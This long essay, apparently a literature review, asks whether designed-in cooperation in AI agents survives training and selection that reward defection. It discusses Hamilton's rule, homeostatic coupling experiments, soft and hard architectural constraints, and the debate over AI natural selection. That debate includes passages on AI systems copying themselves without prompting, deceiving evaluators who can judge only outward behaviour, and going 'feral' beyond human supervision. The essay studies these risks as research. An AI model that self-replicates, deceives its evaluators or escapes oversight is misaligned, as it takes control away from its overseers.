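# Whether cooperation built into AI agents survives training and selection that reward defection

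## The sceptical argument and what would test it

Built-in cooperation is cooperative behaviour that comes from an agent's own structure (its internal links, modules, channels to other agents or learning rule). An agent here is any program or robot that observes its surroundings and acts on them, from a few simulated neurons steering a toy robot to a large language model negotiating by email. Designers more often get agents to help one another by adding a bonus for helping to the reward that training maximises. Designers of built-in cooperation change the agent instead, without adding a bonus.

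The standing objection to these designs is that they won't last. Training and competition both keep changing or replacing agents according to a score. Any process that does this is a form of optimization pressure, whether an algorithm is adjusting a neural network or customers are dropping one product for another. Sceptics argue that if an agent can score higher by taking help and giving none, this pressure will sooner or later produce agents that do exactly that. On their account, the structure that made the agents helpful will either have eroded or still be there but have no effect.

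### What counts as built in

A designer can put cooperation in four places, one of which is a link between agents' internal states. Suppose two robots each have an internal variable that measures their own need, such as how far their battery is from full, and act to reduce it. The designer adds a fraction λ of robot B's need, called the coupling strength, to robot A's variable. A ignores B's need when λ = 0 and responds to it as strongly as to its own when λ = 1.

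A reward module is a part of the agent, often a small neural network, that takes in the agent's observations and outputs a reward that is added to the environment's reward. If the module outputs a positive number whenever a neighbour eats, the agent will learn to let neighbours eat.

A shared channel carries information between agents, so what one agent finds out becomes useful to the others. Examples are a light on a robot that its neighbours can see and a memory that a whole team reads.

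Cooperation can also come from the learning rule, the procedure that updates the agent after each experience. Ordinary rules treat the partner as a fixed part of the environment. Opponent-shaping rules account for how the agent's actions change what the partner learns, so helping now may benefit the agent by teaching the partner to help later.

Linked states and reward modules are close to ordinary reward design, because both change what the agent itself finds rewarding. A module that adds half of the partner's reward to the agent's own is formally equivalent to a reward function with that half written in. The useful distinction is which score the optimizer uses. If the training algorithm maximises the sum, it directly rewards helping, so it's no surprise when helping survives. The sceptic is concerned with the case where the optimizer counts only the agent's own reward, and the module has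 to survive without that direct support. Some set-ups do both, with an inner learning process that follows the modified reward and an outer process that copies or discards agents based on their own reward alone. Shared channels and learning rules raise the problem much less, since they leave the agent's rewards unchanged.

### The donation game

A simple game shows why one might expect cooperation to fail. Two agents meet once, and each can give up 1 point to give the other 3. If both help, each ends with 2 points, and if neither does, each ends with 0. Whatever its partner does, an agent gets 1 point more by not helping, even though both would do better if both helped. This kind of situation is called a social dilemma. An agent defects when it benefits from others' cooperation without cooperating itself, and biologists call such an agent a cheat.

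Suppose a large population of such agents is paired at random, and a share p of them help. Any agent, helpful or not, meets a helper with probability p and so receives 3p points on average. A helper loses 1 point by helping and scores 3p − 1, while a non-helper scores 3p. The gap is 1 point at every value of p. If agents with higher scores leave more copies, the share of helpers shrinks. The average score in the population is 2p, so it shrinks too.

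That result depends heavily on random pairing. Suppose instead that an agent meets its own type with probability r, called assortment, and otherwise draws a partner at random. A helper then meets a helper with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a non-helper does so with probability (1 − r)p, a difference of r. Being a helper therefore brings in 3r more points than being a non-helper and costs 1. At r = 1/2, this is a net gain of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 points.

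| Share of helpers | Helper, random pairing | Non-helper, random pairing | Helper, r = 1/2 | Non-helper, r = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.70 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 1.70 | 2.70 | 1.85 | 1.35 |

The general statement is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Selection favours helping when r times the benefit to the recipient exceeds the loss to the helper. Among relatives, r measures relatedness, which is one half for full siblings in species like ours, and the rule explains why an animal may help its kin even when it loses by doing so. In the donation game, the threshold is r = 1/3.

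The coupling strength λ resembles r, but λ affects an agent's decision, whereas r affects its score. An agent that weighs its partner's points by λ values helping at 3λ − 1, so it helps whenever λ exceeds 1/3, the same threshold as before. In a randomly paired population, an agent with λ = 1/2 always helps and earns 1 point less each time than an uncoupled agent. Raising λ therefore increases cooperation without improving the score an agent gets from cooperating.

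### The argument in four premises

The sceptical argument needs four premises:

1. Defection scores better, on the score that the optimizer actually uses.
2. The optimizer can alter the cooperative structure or bypass it.
3. The pressure lasts long enough to take effect.
4. Nothing returns the cost of cooperating to the cooperator.

If all four premises hold, cooperation should disappear. This follows arithmetically in the donation game with random pairing, so the interesting disagreement is about how often all four hold at once in a real system.

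Premise 1 depends on whose score decides what gets copied. This is the unit of selection, and it need not be a single agent. If an experimenter copies whole pairs according to their joint score, a pair of helpers brings in 4 points, a mixed pair 2 and a pair of defectors 0, so helping wins easily. Neither this case nor one in which helping raises the individual helper's score is evidence against the sceptic. Such evidence would have to come from a case in which helping lowers the score of the unit of selection.

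"Alter or bypass" in premise 2 covers two different failures. Training could shrink λ towards zero, or it could leave λ unchanged while other parts of the network learn to ignore the signal it carries. Finding the link intact after training therefore shows little unless the agent also still helps when helping leaves it worse off. The optimizer has plenty of room to cause either failure if the design uses a soft prior, meaning a built-in bias that leaves every other behaviour learnable, but none if it uses a hard constraint, which makes some behaviour impossible for the agent as long as the constraint stays in place.

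The third premise is often hard to check, because cooperation that lasts through a short experiment may still be dying out. Suppose that being 1 point behind means a helper leaves 10% fewer copies than a non-helper in each generation. Helpers then fall from 99% of the population to 1% in about 87 generations. If the shortfall is 1%, the same fall takes about 914 generations, and an observer who stops after 50 would still count 98% helpers.

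Premise 1 depends only on the payoffs of a single encounter, while premise 4 concerns everything that happens around and after it. Assortment can make up for what an agent gives up by helping, as can a partner who returns the favour, a reputation that attracts help from others, or a tie between cooperation and some trait the agent can't do without. The sceptic has to rule out all of these, while the defender needs only one that is strong enough. In the donation game, for example, assortment of r = 0.2 returns only 0.6 of a point for every point the helper gives up, so helping still loses.

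### Where the pressure comes from

Optimization pressure works at three levels, and a structure can be out of reach at one of them and exposed at another.

Gradient descent is the standard algorithm for training neural networks. It works out, for every trainable weight, which small change would improve the score, makes that change, and repeats this a great many times. It can reach into every trainable part of an agent at once, but only by small steps, and it can't touch anything that the designer has frozen. Small steps can matter. For the agent with λ = 1/2 in the donation game, a cut to 0.45 changes no decision and therefore no score; only a cut past 1/3 pays. An algorithm that follows local improvements has nothing to follow there. (If the agent helps with a probability that rises smoothly with λ, the plateau goes away and so does the protection.)

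Evolutionary search needs no such calculation. The program scores a population of agents, or of modules inside agents, copies the better ones with random changes, and discards the rest. Evolutionary search can cross a plateau by luck or delete a module, but it needs many more trials. Population-based training combines it with gradient descent. Many agents train at once while the program copies the better ones and randomly changes their settings.

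The slowest level is the choice among whole designs by developers and buyers. It can remove anything built into an agent, since a developer can always ship the next version without it. But developers and buyers can also read a description of the product, think ahead, and choose cooperation because they want it. The algorithms at the other levels will select for cooperation itself only if somebody includes it in the score.

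Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, make a similar distinction using a biological comparison. They liken gradient descent on one agent's training loss to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the evolutionary forces that determine which organisms survive and replicate. Evolutionary search falls between the two because it selects among variants, as evolution does, but within one laboratory and by a score the experimenter wrote. The comparison also gives a reason to be careful about applying evidence from one level to another. If a frozen module comes through gradient descent unchanged, that does not show it would survive in a market where buyers have a cheaper alternative.

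### Will AI systems undergo natural selection?

Most of the published debate is about whether the choice among whole designs amounts to natural selection. Hendrycks (2023) made the earlier statement of the sceptical side in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three, since there will be many different systems, developers build new ones out of old ones, and firms imitate whatever sells.

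The argument needs a further step to get from selection to selfishness. Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. He then compares an agent under the rule "never break the law" with one under a weaker rule that amounts to not getting caught. The weaker rule leaves more options open, so the agent under it will do better in the occasional situation where breaking the law would be useful and undetected. This applies premise 1 to any constraint. It assumes that nobody treats an agent differently for being less constrained, but a customer or regulator who can tell the two agents apart might well do so.

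On premise 2 he writes, "For any internal constraint put into place, evolutionary pressure may try to subvert it." Shortly afterwards he proposes his own form of built-in good behaviour, an artificial conscience. This is a separate module that checks the actions an agent might take and removes the morally unacceptable ones, so that the agent behaves well even when no one is watching. He considers such internal mechanisms necessary but not sufficient. He points out that the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and that AI generations could be very short. He also discusses how helping might benefit the helper, but argues that reciprocity between humans and AIs lasts only while humans have something to offer in return, and that kin selection would lead AIs to favour other AIs.

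Hendrycks is worried about whether AIs will be altruistic towards humans, but he finds it reasonable to expect that reciprocity could emerge among AIs. So someone who doubts that agents built to help each other will keep doing so can use his premises, but not all of his conclusions.

*The Selfish Machine?* (2025), by Boudry and Friederich, replies to Hendrycks. Boudry's Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reprints its abstract. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that foresighted, intelligent agents direct it. Humans directed the evolution of dogs and crops, and breeders were free to choose docility. Boudry and Friederich say the same is true of AI systems, and that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish traits if buyers want obedient products. They accept that the danger could be grave if superintelligent AIs "go feral", reproducing without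 human supervision and competing in a truly Darwinian way.

The dispute resumed in April 2026, when *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Tierra, an older experiment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time, is an ecosystem, and it produced parasites and parasites of those parasites. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent system, uses a language model to write new versions of coding agents and keeps an archive of them. Müller and his co-authors see techniques like this as moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, disagrees, because people still choose the coding benchmarks that determine which agents have descendants.

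The paper's main objection to the comparison with dogs is that breeders picked traits with little bearing on control, such as coat colour or milk yield, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutes behind the paper, says this may erode control. Boudry replies that decades of selecting chess programs for strength have not made them any harder to control. I think this example is weaker than it looks, because no chess program has any occasion to resist its owner.

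They also object that nobody controls copying centrally. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and modify them, so even if the original firm selects for docility, later platforms may select for engagement and attackers for offensive capability. Boudry replies that selection by many separate people is still breeding, as when countless medieval farmers bred crops with no central programme. He adds that varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems converge on one selfish type. On his account, an agent that a criminal has bred for crime is a harm caused by humans, not a product of blind evolution.

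Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that as systems grow more complex, evaluators can judge them only by outward behaviour, and that such tests are unlikely to catch a rare catastrophic failure. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, though they grant that this is not yet a result of evolution. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that evaluators can judge only outward behaviour, but notes that breeders managed with nothing else for millennia. He also argues that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its future propagation does not depend on whether the deception works. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, where he says that laboratories respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining and selecting against it in later releases. If they do, a model's behaviour in use has some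 influence on which models come next.

The sceptical argument about built-in cooperation doesn't depend on AI becoming feral. A breeder who scores agents on their own earnings will remove helping that lowers those earnings as effectively as an ecosystem would, and gradient descent can do so within a single training run. The domestication argument implies that selection will preserve the traits buyers want, and buyers want agents that are helpful to them. It's much less clear that someone who buys an agent to bargain for them wants it to share the gains with the other party's agent. Boudry and Friederich may be right about docility towards owners, but that wouldn't show that agents with different owners will cooperate.

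The exchange mostly lacks measurement. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say it will remain hard to govern by until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, similarly call the warnings about AI evolution largely abstract, and offer a simulated market of language-model agents as a first piece of evidence.

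## Agents whose internal state is linked to a partner's need

The two robots with linked batteries have close counterparts in published simulations. The simulated agents are homeostatic, meaning that each has an internal variable, such as energy, and acts to keep it near a set point, as a thermostat does with temperature. The agent's distress is the gap between the variable and its set point. Most reinforcement-learning agents get their rewards from the environment, but a homeostatic agent's reward depends on changes in its own distress, and is positive when distress falls and negative when it rises.

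A partner's need can reach such an agent in two ways. The agent may observe it, so that the partner's energy level is one more input to its decisions. Or the need may enter the agent's own state:

coupled distress = own distress + λ × partner's distress

If an agent has a distress of 0.1 and its partner has a distress of 0.6, the agent's coupled distress at λ = 0.5 is 0.4 (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6). Feeding the partner up to the set point lowers the agent's coupled distress to 0.1. If the agent only observed the partner, its distress would stay at 0.1 throughout, so it would gain nothing by helping.

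### Observation against coupling

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man compared the two routes in three small simulated worlds. Their longer paper, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), adds agents that must learn to read each other's needs.

The simplest world copies an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to a Partner that can't act. Energy is either high or low. High energy turns low with a probability of 0.1 per step, and only food restores it. Eating is always the better choice for the Possessor's own energy, because it guarantees that energy will be high.

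Some Possessors had no access to the Partner's state, some observed it, some had a coupling through which the Partner's distress counted toward their own with a weight of 0.5, and some had both the coupling and the observation. Possessors without the coupling rarely passed food, even when they could observe the Partner. Their episodes stayed short because an episode ends for both agents once either has had low energy for ten steps in a row. With the coupling, both agents stayed alive much longer. Possessors with only the coupling passed food indiscriminately because they couldn't tell when the Partner needed it, while those that could also observe the Partner were more selective.

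The uncoupled Possessors let the Partner starve even though this ended their own episode too, probably because of the form of the reward. Ignoring discounting, an agent's rewards add up to its distress at the start minus its distress at the end, so surviving longer does not in itself increase the total.

Yoshida and Man got the same result in two other environments. The first is a five-cell corridor, where the Possessor has to fetch food from one end and carry it to a Partner stuck at the other. The second is an open field, where both agents can move and gather food, but an agent that runs too low on energy or has a random accident can't move until the other brings it food. Even an uncoupled agent therefore has a possible reason to help in the field, since it may need rescuing later, but the uncoupled agents still didn't learn to help.

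In the later experiments, the Possessor had no direct access to the Partner's energy. Each agent displayed an "expression", five numbers that the same fixed network computed from its energy. The Possessor trained a decoder to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applied the decoder to the Partner's. In the corridor, pairs survived for about 350 steps on average when the Possessor only observed and 2,147 when it had only the coupling. With both, they survived for 2,625 steps when the Possessor observed the raw expression and 2,812 when it observed the decoded energy instead. Coupled pairs with an untrained decoder survived for 1,125 to 1,628 steps, which Yoshida and Man hadn't expected and don't fully explain.

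None of this training favoured weakening the coupling. Its weight was fixed at 0.5, and the algorithm maximised the coupled reward, so training rewarded helping directly. The decoder did learn, but reward could not alter it because it was trained on how accurately it recovered the Possessor's own energy. If it had been trained on reward, it might have learned to indicate that every Partner was well fed.

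The observation condition is more relevant to the sceptical argument. Those Possessors received the Partner's state as an input but were trained only on their own distress, and they did not use the input to help. If the rest of the network could learn to ignore a coupling signal, an optimizer that counted only the agent's own energy would presumably produce agents that don't use that signal to help either. But these Possessors had never helped, so we can't infer from this result how quickly an established habit of helping would disappear.

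### A link that can be cut

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the comparison with a small, inspectable, hand-written controller that does not learn. The agent simulates possible sequences of actions, predicts its own internal state after each, and picks the sequence with the best score. The score has no separate term for the partner's welfare, so the partner's distress can affect it only through λ.

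In a one-step task, the agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and one item of food, and its partner starts with 0.20. An exact calculation shows that the agent switches from eating the food to passing it when the coupling strength λ reaches about 0.91. Without coupling, the agent ends with 0.79 and the partner with 0.19. With λ at 0.95, they end with 0.54 and 0.44. Sanyal also built a corridor task in which the agent must fetch the food, cross a hazard and hand the food over. There the coupled agent passes the food at step 9, which lowers its own final energy from 0.745 to 0.605 and raises the partner's from 0.02 to 0.27.

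Sanyal then cut the link, and helping stopped in both tasks. It also stopped when he left the link in place but fed it an incorrect signal of the partner's energy. A sham operation that left the link intact did not affect helping. The incorrect-signal result seems to conflict with Yoshida and Man's corridor, where even an untrained decoder produced some helping. Their agents could learn, though, and may have adapted to a distorted signal.

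Sanyal argues that the coupling is more than a renamed social reward, because the partner's distress alters the agent's state before the agent plans, and removing that path ends the helping. But removing a reward bonus would end the helping too, so although the damage tests identify the cause of the helping precisely, they don't distinguish linked states from reward design. The failure of observation alone to produce helping is also less informative here than in a learning agent because, as Sanyal grants, setting λ to 0 removes the only path by which the partner's state could affect the score.

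The corridor task also shows that coupling doesn't guarantee help. Sanyal tried λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 under three levels of metabolic load, which changes how much energy the agent burns and how much it gets from food. Under low load, the agent helped at every tested value from 0.25 up, and its own losses rose sharply at λ = 1. Under medium and high load, it didn't help at any tested value within the 18 steps of an episode. A designer who picks a λ that produces help in an easy environment therefore can't assume it will do so in a harder one, even if training leaves λ unchanged.

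### What selection on energy would do

In the one-step task the helper gives up 0.25 of energy and the partner gains 0.25. On raw energy, Hamilton's rule then fails for any r below 1, and even an agent that always met exact copies of itself would only break even. (Yoshida and Man's open field had such pairs, since both agents ran on the same network weights.)

However, energy may be worth more to an agent that has less of it. If an agent's reproductive success rises with the logarithm of its energy, doubling that energy is worth the same at any level. The helper then loses 0.38 and the partner gains 0.84, so selection favours helping when their relatedness, r, exceeds 0.45, as it would for full siblings. The corridor task is more favourable to helping on either measure.

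| Sanyal's task | Helper loses | Partner gains | r needed, raw energy | r needed, log energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Corridor | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

Helping requires even less sacrifice in Yoshida and Man's first world. Passing food to a Partner with low energy always restores the Partner's energy, while a Possessor with high energy runs a one-in-ten risk of an equal drop. The benefit is ten times the expected loss, so any relatedness r above 0.1 would be enough to favor helping. Relatedness has had the predicted effect in at least one simulation. Boing Boing (2011) reported on a study in *PLoS Biology* in which virtual robots evolved to share more food the more closely related they were. In that study, however, sharing itself evolved, without a λ to produce it.

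With random pairing, r is 0, so none of these ratios prevents selection from lowering λ. Suppose evolutionary search tuned λ in Sanyal's one-step task and scored each agent on its own final energy. Agents with λ below 0.91 would end with 0.79 energy, while those above it, the helpers, would end with 0.54. If agents left copies in proportion to that energy, helpers would fall from 99% of the population to 1% in about 24 generations. λ needn't shrink to zero, because selection has no effect on it below 0.91.

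Gradient descent would not change a λ of 0.95, because it lies on the same kind of plateau as in the donation game. But learning agents commonly choose actions with probabilities that shift smoothly, and training such an agent on its own energy would steadily lower λ.

Selecting agents by how many steps they survive could reverse the outcome. In Yoshida and Man's corridor, coupled pairs with a trained decoder lived six to eight times as long as pairs with observation alone, and the Partner's death ended the Possessor's episode. Selection on survival would therefore favour the coupling even among strangers. This would not show that the coupling survives selection that rewards defection, because helping would raise the helper's own score. Sanyal removed this dependence from his tasks, so the partner can die without ending the agent's episode.

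### Couplings that learn or evolve

No published experiment appears to have trained or evolved λ itself in a homeostatic agent. Similar weights have been varied, computed or learned in other kinds of agent.

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) varies the weight λ separately for two agents in a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Cooperation rises steeply around a threshold in λ, and the paper also examines exploitation in pairs with unequal values. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) instead computes the weight from the similarity of two agents' artificial genotypes. When the genotypes differ in one of four positions, the weight makes cooperating the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma,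 whatever the other agent does. The weight corresponds to r in Hamilton's rule, but it can't erode because a formula sets it.

Other designs let the weight change. Agents in *D3C* (2020) learn how much of one another's losses to mix into their own. Their learning rule keeps the current mix while the loss is falling and changes it otherwise. The rule derives from the price of anarchy, which compares the group's total loss when every agent follows its own interest with the lowest total the group could reach. Concern for the group is therefore built into the learning rule from the start. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) similarly builds it into the score, by evolving reward modules on a group's total return.

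*Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023) comes closer to the sceptic's case, because each agent adjusts its orientation, a parameter that affects how the agents' rewards combine, by gradient steps on an individual objective. But the algorithm evaluates an orientation by what happens after all the agents have updated their behaviour. An orientation can therefore make up for reward it loses an agent by changing what the others learn, which a λ inside a single agent can't do directly.

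The closest thing to an evolved λ is the mathematical model in *Learning to cooperate* (Dridi and Akçay, 2016). It adds trial-and-error learning to an earlier model of which motives are stable under selection when they drive behaviour, from *A theory for the evolution of other-regard integrating proximate and ultimate perspectives* (Akçay, Van Cleve and colleagues, 2009). Agents meet at random and play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, guided by inborn rewards for its four possible outcomes, but they leave offspring according to their material payoffs alone. The sceptical argument depends on this combination of learning from a modified reward and selection on the real one.

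Agents with unconditional regard for others, which found cooperating rewarding whatever their partner did, lost ground to each of three rival types in pairwise competition and could persist only in some mixed populations. Dridi and Akçay then let the weights in a reward formula evolve. The weight on the partner's payoff, the closest equivalent of λ, stayed negative at every ratio of benefit to cost. A second weight, on the product of both players' payoffs, made the partner's success count for more when the agent did well. This weight stayed near zero at low ratios and jumped to about 0.5 above a threshold.

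At high ratios the second weight outweighs the negative one, so the formula as a whole rewards an agent when its partner gains and doesn't amount to spite. Even at those ratios, mutual cooperation didn't become more common, though one-sided cooperation replaced some of the mutual defection. Sanyal's one-step task has a ratio of only 1 on raw energy, while these simulations used ratios of 2 and above, so the model gives little reason to expect λ to survive in that task.

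The number of rounds also mattered. When the rewards for the four outcomes could evolve freely, those that favoured mutual cooperation but penalised being exploited did well in games of 150 rounds, though purely selfish rewards also persisted at every ratio. With only 10 rounds, selfish rewards became the most common type throughout, because the other agents had too little time to learn to defect against the selfish ones.

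Selection might keep a link between agents' internal states for reasons unrelated to helping. Mafessoni and Lachmann (2019), in *The complexity of understanding others as the evolutionary origin of empathy*, model observers that predict others' behaviour by running their own neural circuits for it. This can be an advantage in complex environments. But the observer also needs to inhibit those circuits to avoid copying the behaviour, and this inhibition could leave the link intact while stopping it from producing help.

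The link can also fail because the partner stops showing its need. *Pain expressiveness and altruistic behavior* describes a simulation in which agents evolved by selection over many generations. Injured agents could show that they were hurt, and others could help them. Once other agents could exploit the injured, the expression of pain fell to near zero, although altruists remained in the population.

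## Soft priors and hard constraints in trained networks

No experiment appears to have trained λ itself, so the best measurements of what gradient descent does to built-in structure come from work on image classifiers and physics models, which involves no social dilemmas. Designers of these models often build a symmetry, or a preference for nearby information, into a network's layers. Several groups have trained such networks on data that contradict the structure and measured how much of it remained. The parallel with cooperation is imperfect, since a dataset stays the same during training but an agent's partners may change. Still, these experiments isolate the second premise of the sceptical argument, that the optimizer can alter or bypass the structure.

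### A constrained path beside a free one

The structure in most of this work is equivariance. A network is equivariant to rotation if rotating its input rotates its output by the same amount and changes nothing else. A model that predicts how a pendulum swings should have this property, because turning the whole setup about a vertical axis turns the swing with it. A steady wind breaks the symmetry because its direction doesn't turn with the setup.

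Designers can impose equivariance as a hard constraint by allowing only weight matrices that respect the symmetry. The network then can't represent the effect of the wind, however much windy data it trains on. Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, turned this constraint into a soft prior. In each layer, they added an unconstrained matrix B to the constrained matrix A. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and the penalty is much heavier on B. In the pendulum experiments, the penalty on a weight in B was 100,000 times the penalty on a weight of the same size in A.

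Anything that both matrices can express incurs a smaller penalty in A, so B stays small on symmetric data. But A can't express the wind, so some error remains that only a larger B can reduce. Suppose that opening the free path by a small amount b lowers the error by gb and adds a penalty of cb². The best choice is b = g/(2c), which is above zero for every positive g. A squared penalty therefore limits how far the free path opens but can't keep it closed, because when b is close to zero the penalty is much smaller than the reduction in error.

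Finzi and colleagues compared this soft network with a fully constrained one and a fully free one on two physics problems. When the symmetry was exact, the soft network did about as well as the constrained one, and when it was approximate, the soft network beat both. When they built in the wrong symmetry, the constrained network couldn't predict accurately, but the soft one did as well as the free one. They also found that the trained networks departed substantially further from equivariance after training on data with a broken symmetry.

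However, a soft prior can survive ordinary training, even where it makes predictions somewhat less accurate. On a simulated hopping robot, free networks violated the approximate front-back symmetry by 98% on the paper's measure, while networks with the soft prior violated it by 32% and predicted better. On a simulated four-legged robot, the soft networks stayed slightly closer to the symmetry (31% against 36%) but predicted worse.

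A cooperative version of this design would have one path, A, that can only produce helping and a second, penalised path, B, that can produce any behaviour. If defecting earns a higher payoff, training on the agent's own payoff would make the agent rely more on B, and this shift would grow with the temptation to defect. Freezing A wouldn't help much, because B can learn to cancel its output. For example, if A adds a fixed 0.4 to the agent's score for helping, B can cancel that by learning to add −0.4.

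### Gates that can open

d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, gave training a more visible way out of the built-in structure. Their network is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and combines information from different patches in each layer. The parts that do the combining, called attention heads, normally select patches by content, wherever they are in the image. Each head in ConViT's first ten layers can also select patches by position, and at the start its positional choice is a patch close by. A trainable gate g sets the mix:

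attention = g × attention by position + (1 − g) × attention by content

Each gate is a smooth function of an underlying number that starts at 1, which sets the gate to 0.73. D'Ascoli and colleagues avoided a much larger starting value so that the gates wouldn't get stuck. If the number started at 10, the gate would be almost exactly 1, and the same small change in the number would move the gate about 4,300 times less than at 1. A designer who wanted the structure to last could choose such a high starting value. This would slow plain gradient descent enormously, but it would have less effect on the many training algorithms that scale up small gradients, and none on evolutionary search that can jump straight to a low value.

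After 300 passes through ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the average gate had fallen in every layer. It had reached roughly zero in layers 6 to 10, so those layers made almost no use of position, though some heads in layers 1 to 5 kept a high gate value.

The gates survived mostly where training favours locality anyway, so they don't by themselves show that built-in structure withstood training. d'Ascoli and colleagues also tracked a standard transformer with no built-in preference for nearby patches. Its attention became more local in the first few passes, then stayed local in the lower layers and spread out in the upper ones. The one trace of ConViT's starting point was that its attention was still more local overall than the standard network's when training ended.

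Gradient descent can also tune the amount of symmetry directly. Van der Ouderaa, Romero and van der Wilk (2022), in *Relaxing Equivariance Constraints with Non-stationary Continuous Filters*, built a layer that is exactly equivariant when certain parameters are zero and becomes less so as they grow. On two image-classification tasks, learning these parameters by gradient descent worked at least as well as picking the best values by trial.

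In the long run, what training rewards seems to matter more than what the designer built in. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how much the outputs of 410 trained image classifiers changed under tiny shifts, rotations and shears of the image. Convolutional networks have shift equivariance built in and transformers do not, but the study found no significant difference in equivariance between the two among models of equal accuracy. Model size, the amount of data and the training method had larger effects than architectural changes meant to improve equivariance.

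The same measurements show that a network with built-in symmetry can be less symmetric than its design suggests. Each convolution respects shifts of a whole pixel, but other common layers distort fine detail in a way that breaks the symmetry for smaller shifts, so a guarantee about one component doesn't necessarily hold for the whole network.

More recent work is more favorable to built-in structure. *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (Vadgama, Islam and colleagues, 2025) compared more and less constrained versions of one architecture on molecules, three-dimensional shapes and human motion. The more constrained versions did better when the symmetry matched the task, and giving the less constrained versions more capacity didn't fully close the gap. For cooperation, this is evidence about the easy case, where the built-in structure raises the score.

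### How long a wrong prior lasts

Bayes' rule shows why enough evidence overrides a soft prior. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that cooperating pays better than defecting, and the payoffs in each episode are 1.1 times as likely if defecting pays better than if cooperating does. Each episode then divides the odds by 1.1, so they fall below 1 to 1 after 73 episodes. Starting at a million to one only delays this to episode 145. If the agent instead starts with a probability of zero that defecting pays better, no number of episodes changes that, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and zero stays zero.

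This calculation assumes that every episode is informative. An agent that learns by trial and error learns the reward for defecting mainly by defecting. If it defects only as often as its current odds imply, and learns only from those episodes, it needs about 11,000 episodes to get the required 73 informative ones. A strong soft prior therefore lasts for a while because it limits how much evidence against it the agent gathers. This effect is weaker if the agent can learn from others' experience or if its designers add random exploration.

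A training penalty can also be more durable than a Bayesian prior. Bayes' rule counts the prior once, so its influence shrinks as data accumulates. Many training programs instead add the same penalty to the average error at every step, so more data doesn't dilute it. The free path then opens until the gain and the penalty balance, and stays there. The designer of such a program can hold departures to a chosen size for as long as the penalty remains, but needs a large penalty to keep them small when the gain from departing is large.

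The size of the contradiction matters too. Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *The Symmetry Budget*, worked this out exactly for a small model, in which a network learns a linear map on d numbers arranged in a circle. A fully symmetric architecture treats every position on the circle alike and has d parameters to estimate, while an unconstrained one has d². The true map is symmetric except for a defect of size ε. With n noisy examples, where σ is the size of the noise, the expected errors are approximately:

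symmetric: ε² + σ²d/n

unconstrained: σ²d²/n

The symmetric network has an error of ε² however much data it has, because it can't represent the defect. The unconstrained network avoids this error but needs more data to estimate its parameters. The two networks perform equally well at a critical sample size of n* = σ²d(d − 1)/ε². The symmetric network is better with fewer samples than this, and the unconstrained one is better with more. Mohammad and colleagues checked the formula in simulations with d = 12 and σ = 0.5.

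| Size of the defect, ε | Predicted critical sample size | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,300 | 3,357 |
| 0.2 | 825 | 926 |
| 0.4 | 206 | 224 |
| 0.8 | 52 | 70 |

When the defects in a symmetry have no particular pattern, a partly symmetric network is never best. (A correction term is labeled convex in the theorem, which wouldn't rule out an intermediate optimum. The term is actually concave, as in the proof, and the conclusion stands.) A partly symmetric network can be best when the defect leaves a smaller symmetry nearly intact. In one such test, full symmetry was best up to about 50 examples, the smaller symmetry from about 80 to 2,500, and no symmetry from about 5,000. The exact results hold for linear maps, circular symmetry and Gaussian inputs. A small nonlinear network showed a similar crossover, which Mohammad and colleagues treat only as a check.

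This result is about a designer choosing between architectures, so it applies to gradient descent only by analogy. But a similar square law holds for detecting any small difference in noisy scores. If the gain from defecting is ten times smaller, detecting it takes roughly a hundred times as many episodes. Built-in cooperation may therefore survive a short, noisy training run only because the run has too few episodes to detect the gain from defecting.

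### What a hard constraint guarantees

A hard constraint corresponds to a prior probability of zero. The simplest version is masking, in which the program sets the probability of certain actions to zero before the agent chooses. The agent never takes those actions, so it never receives a reward for them that training could reinforce. This guarantee holds only if the program applies the mask correctly.

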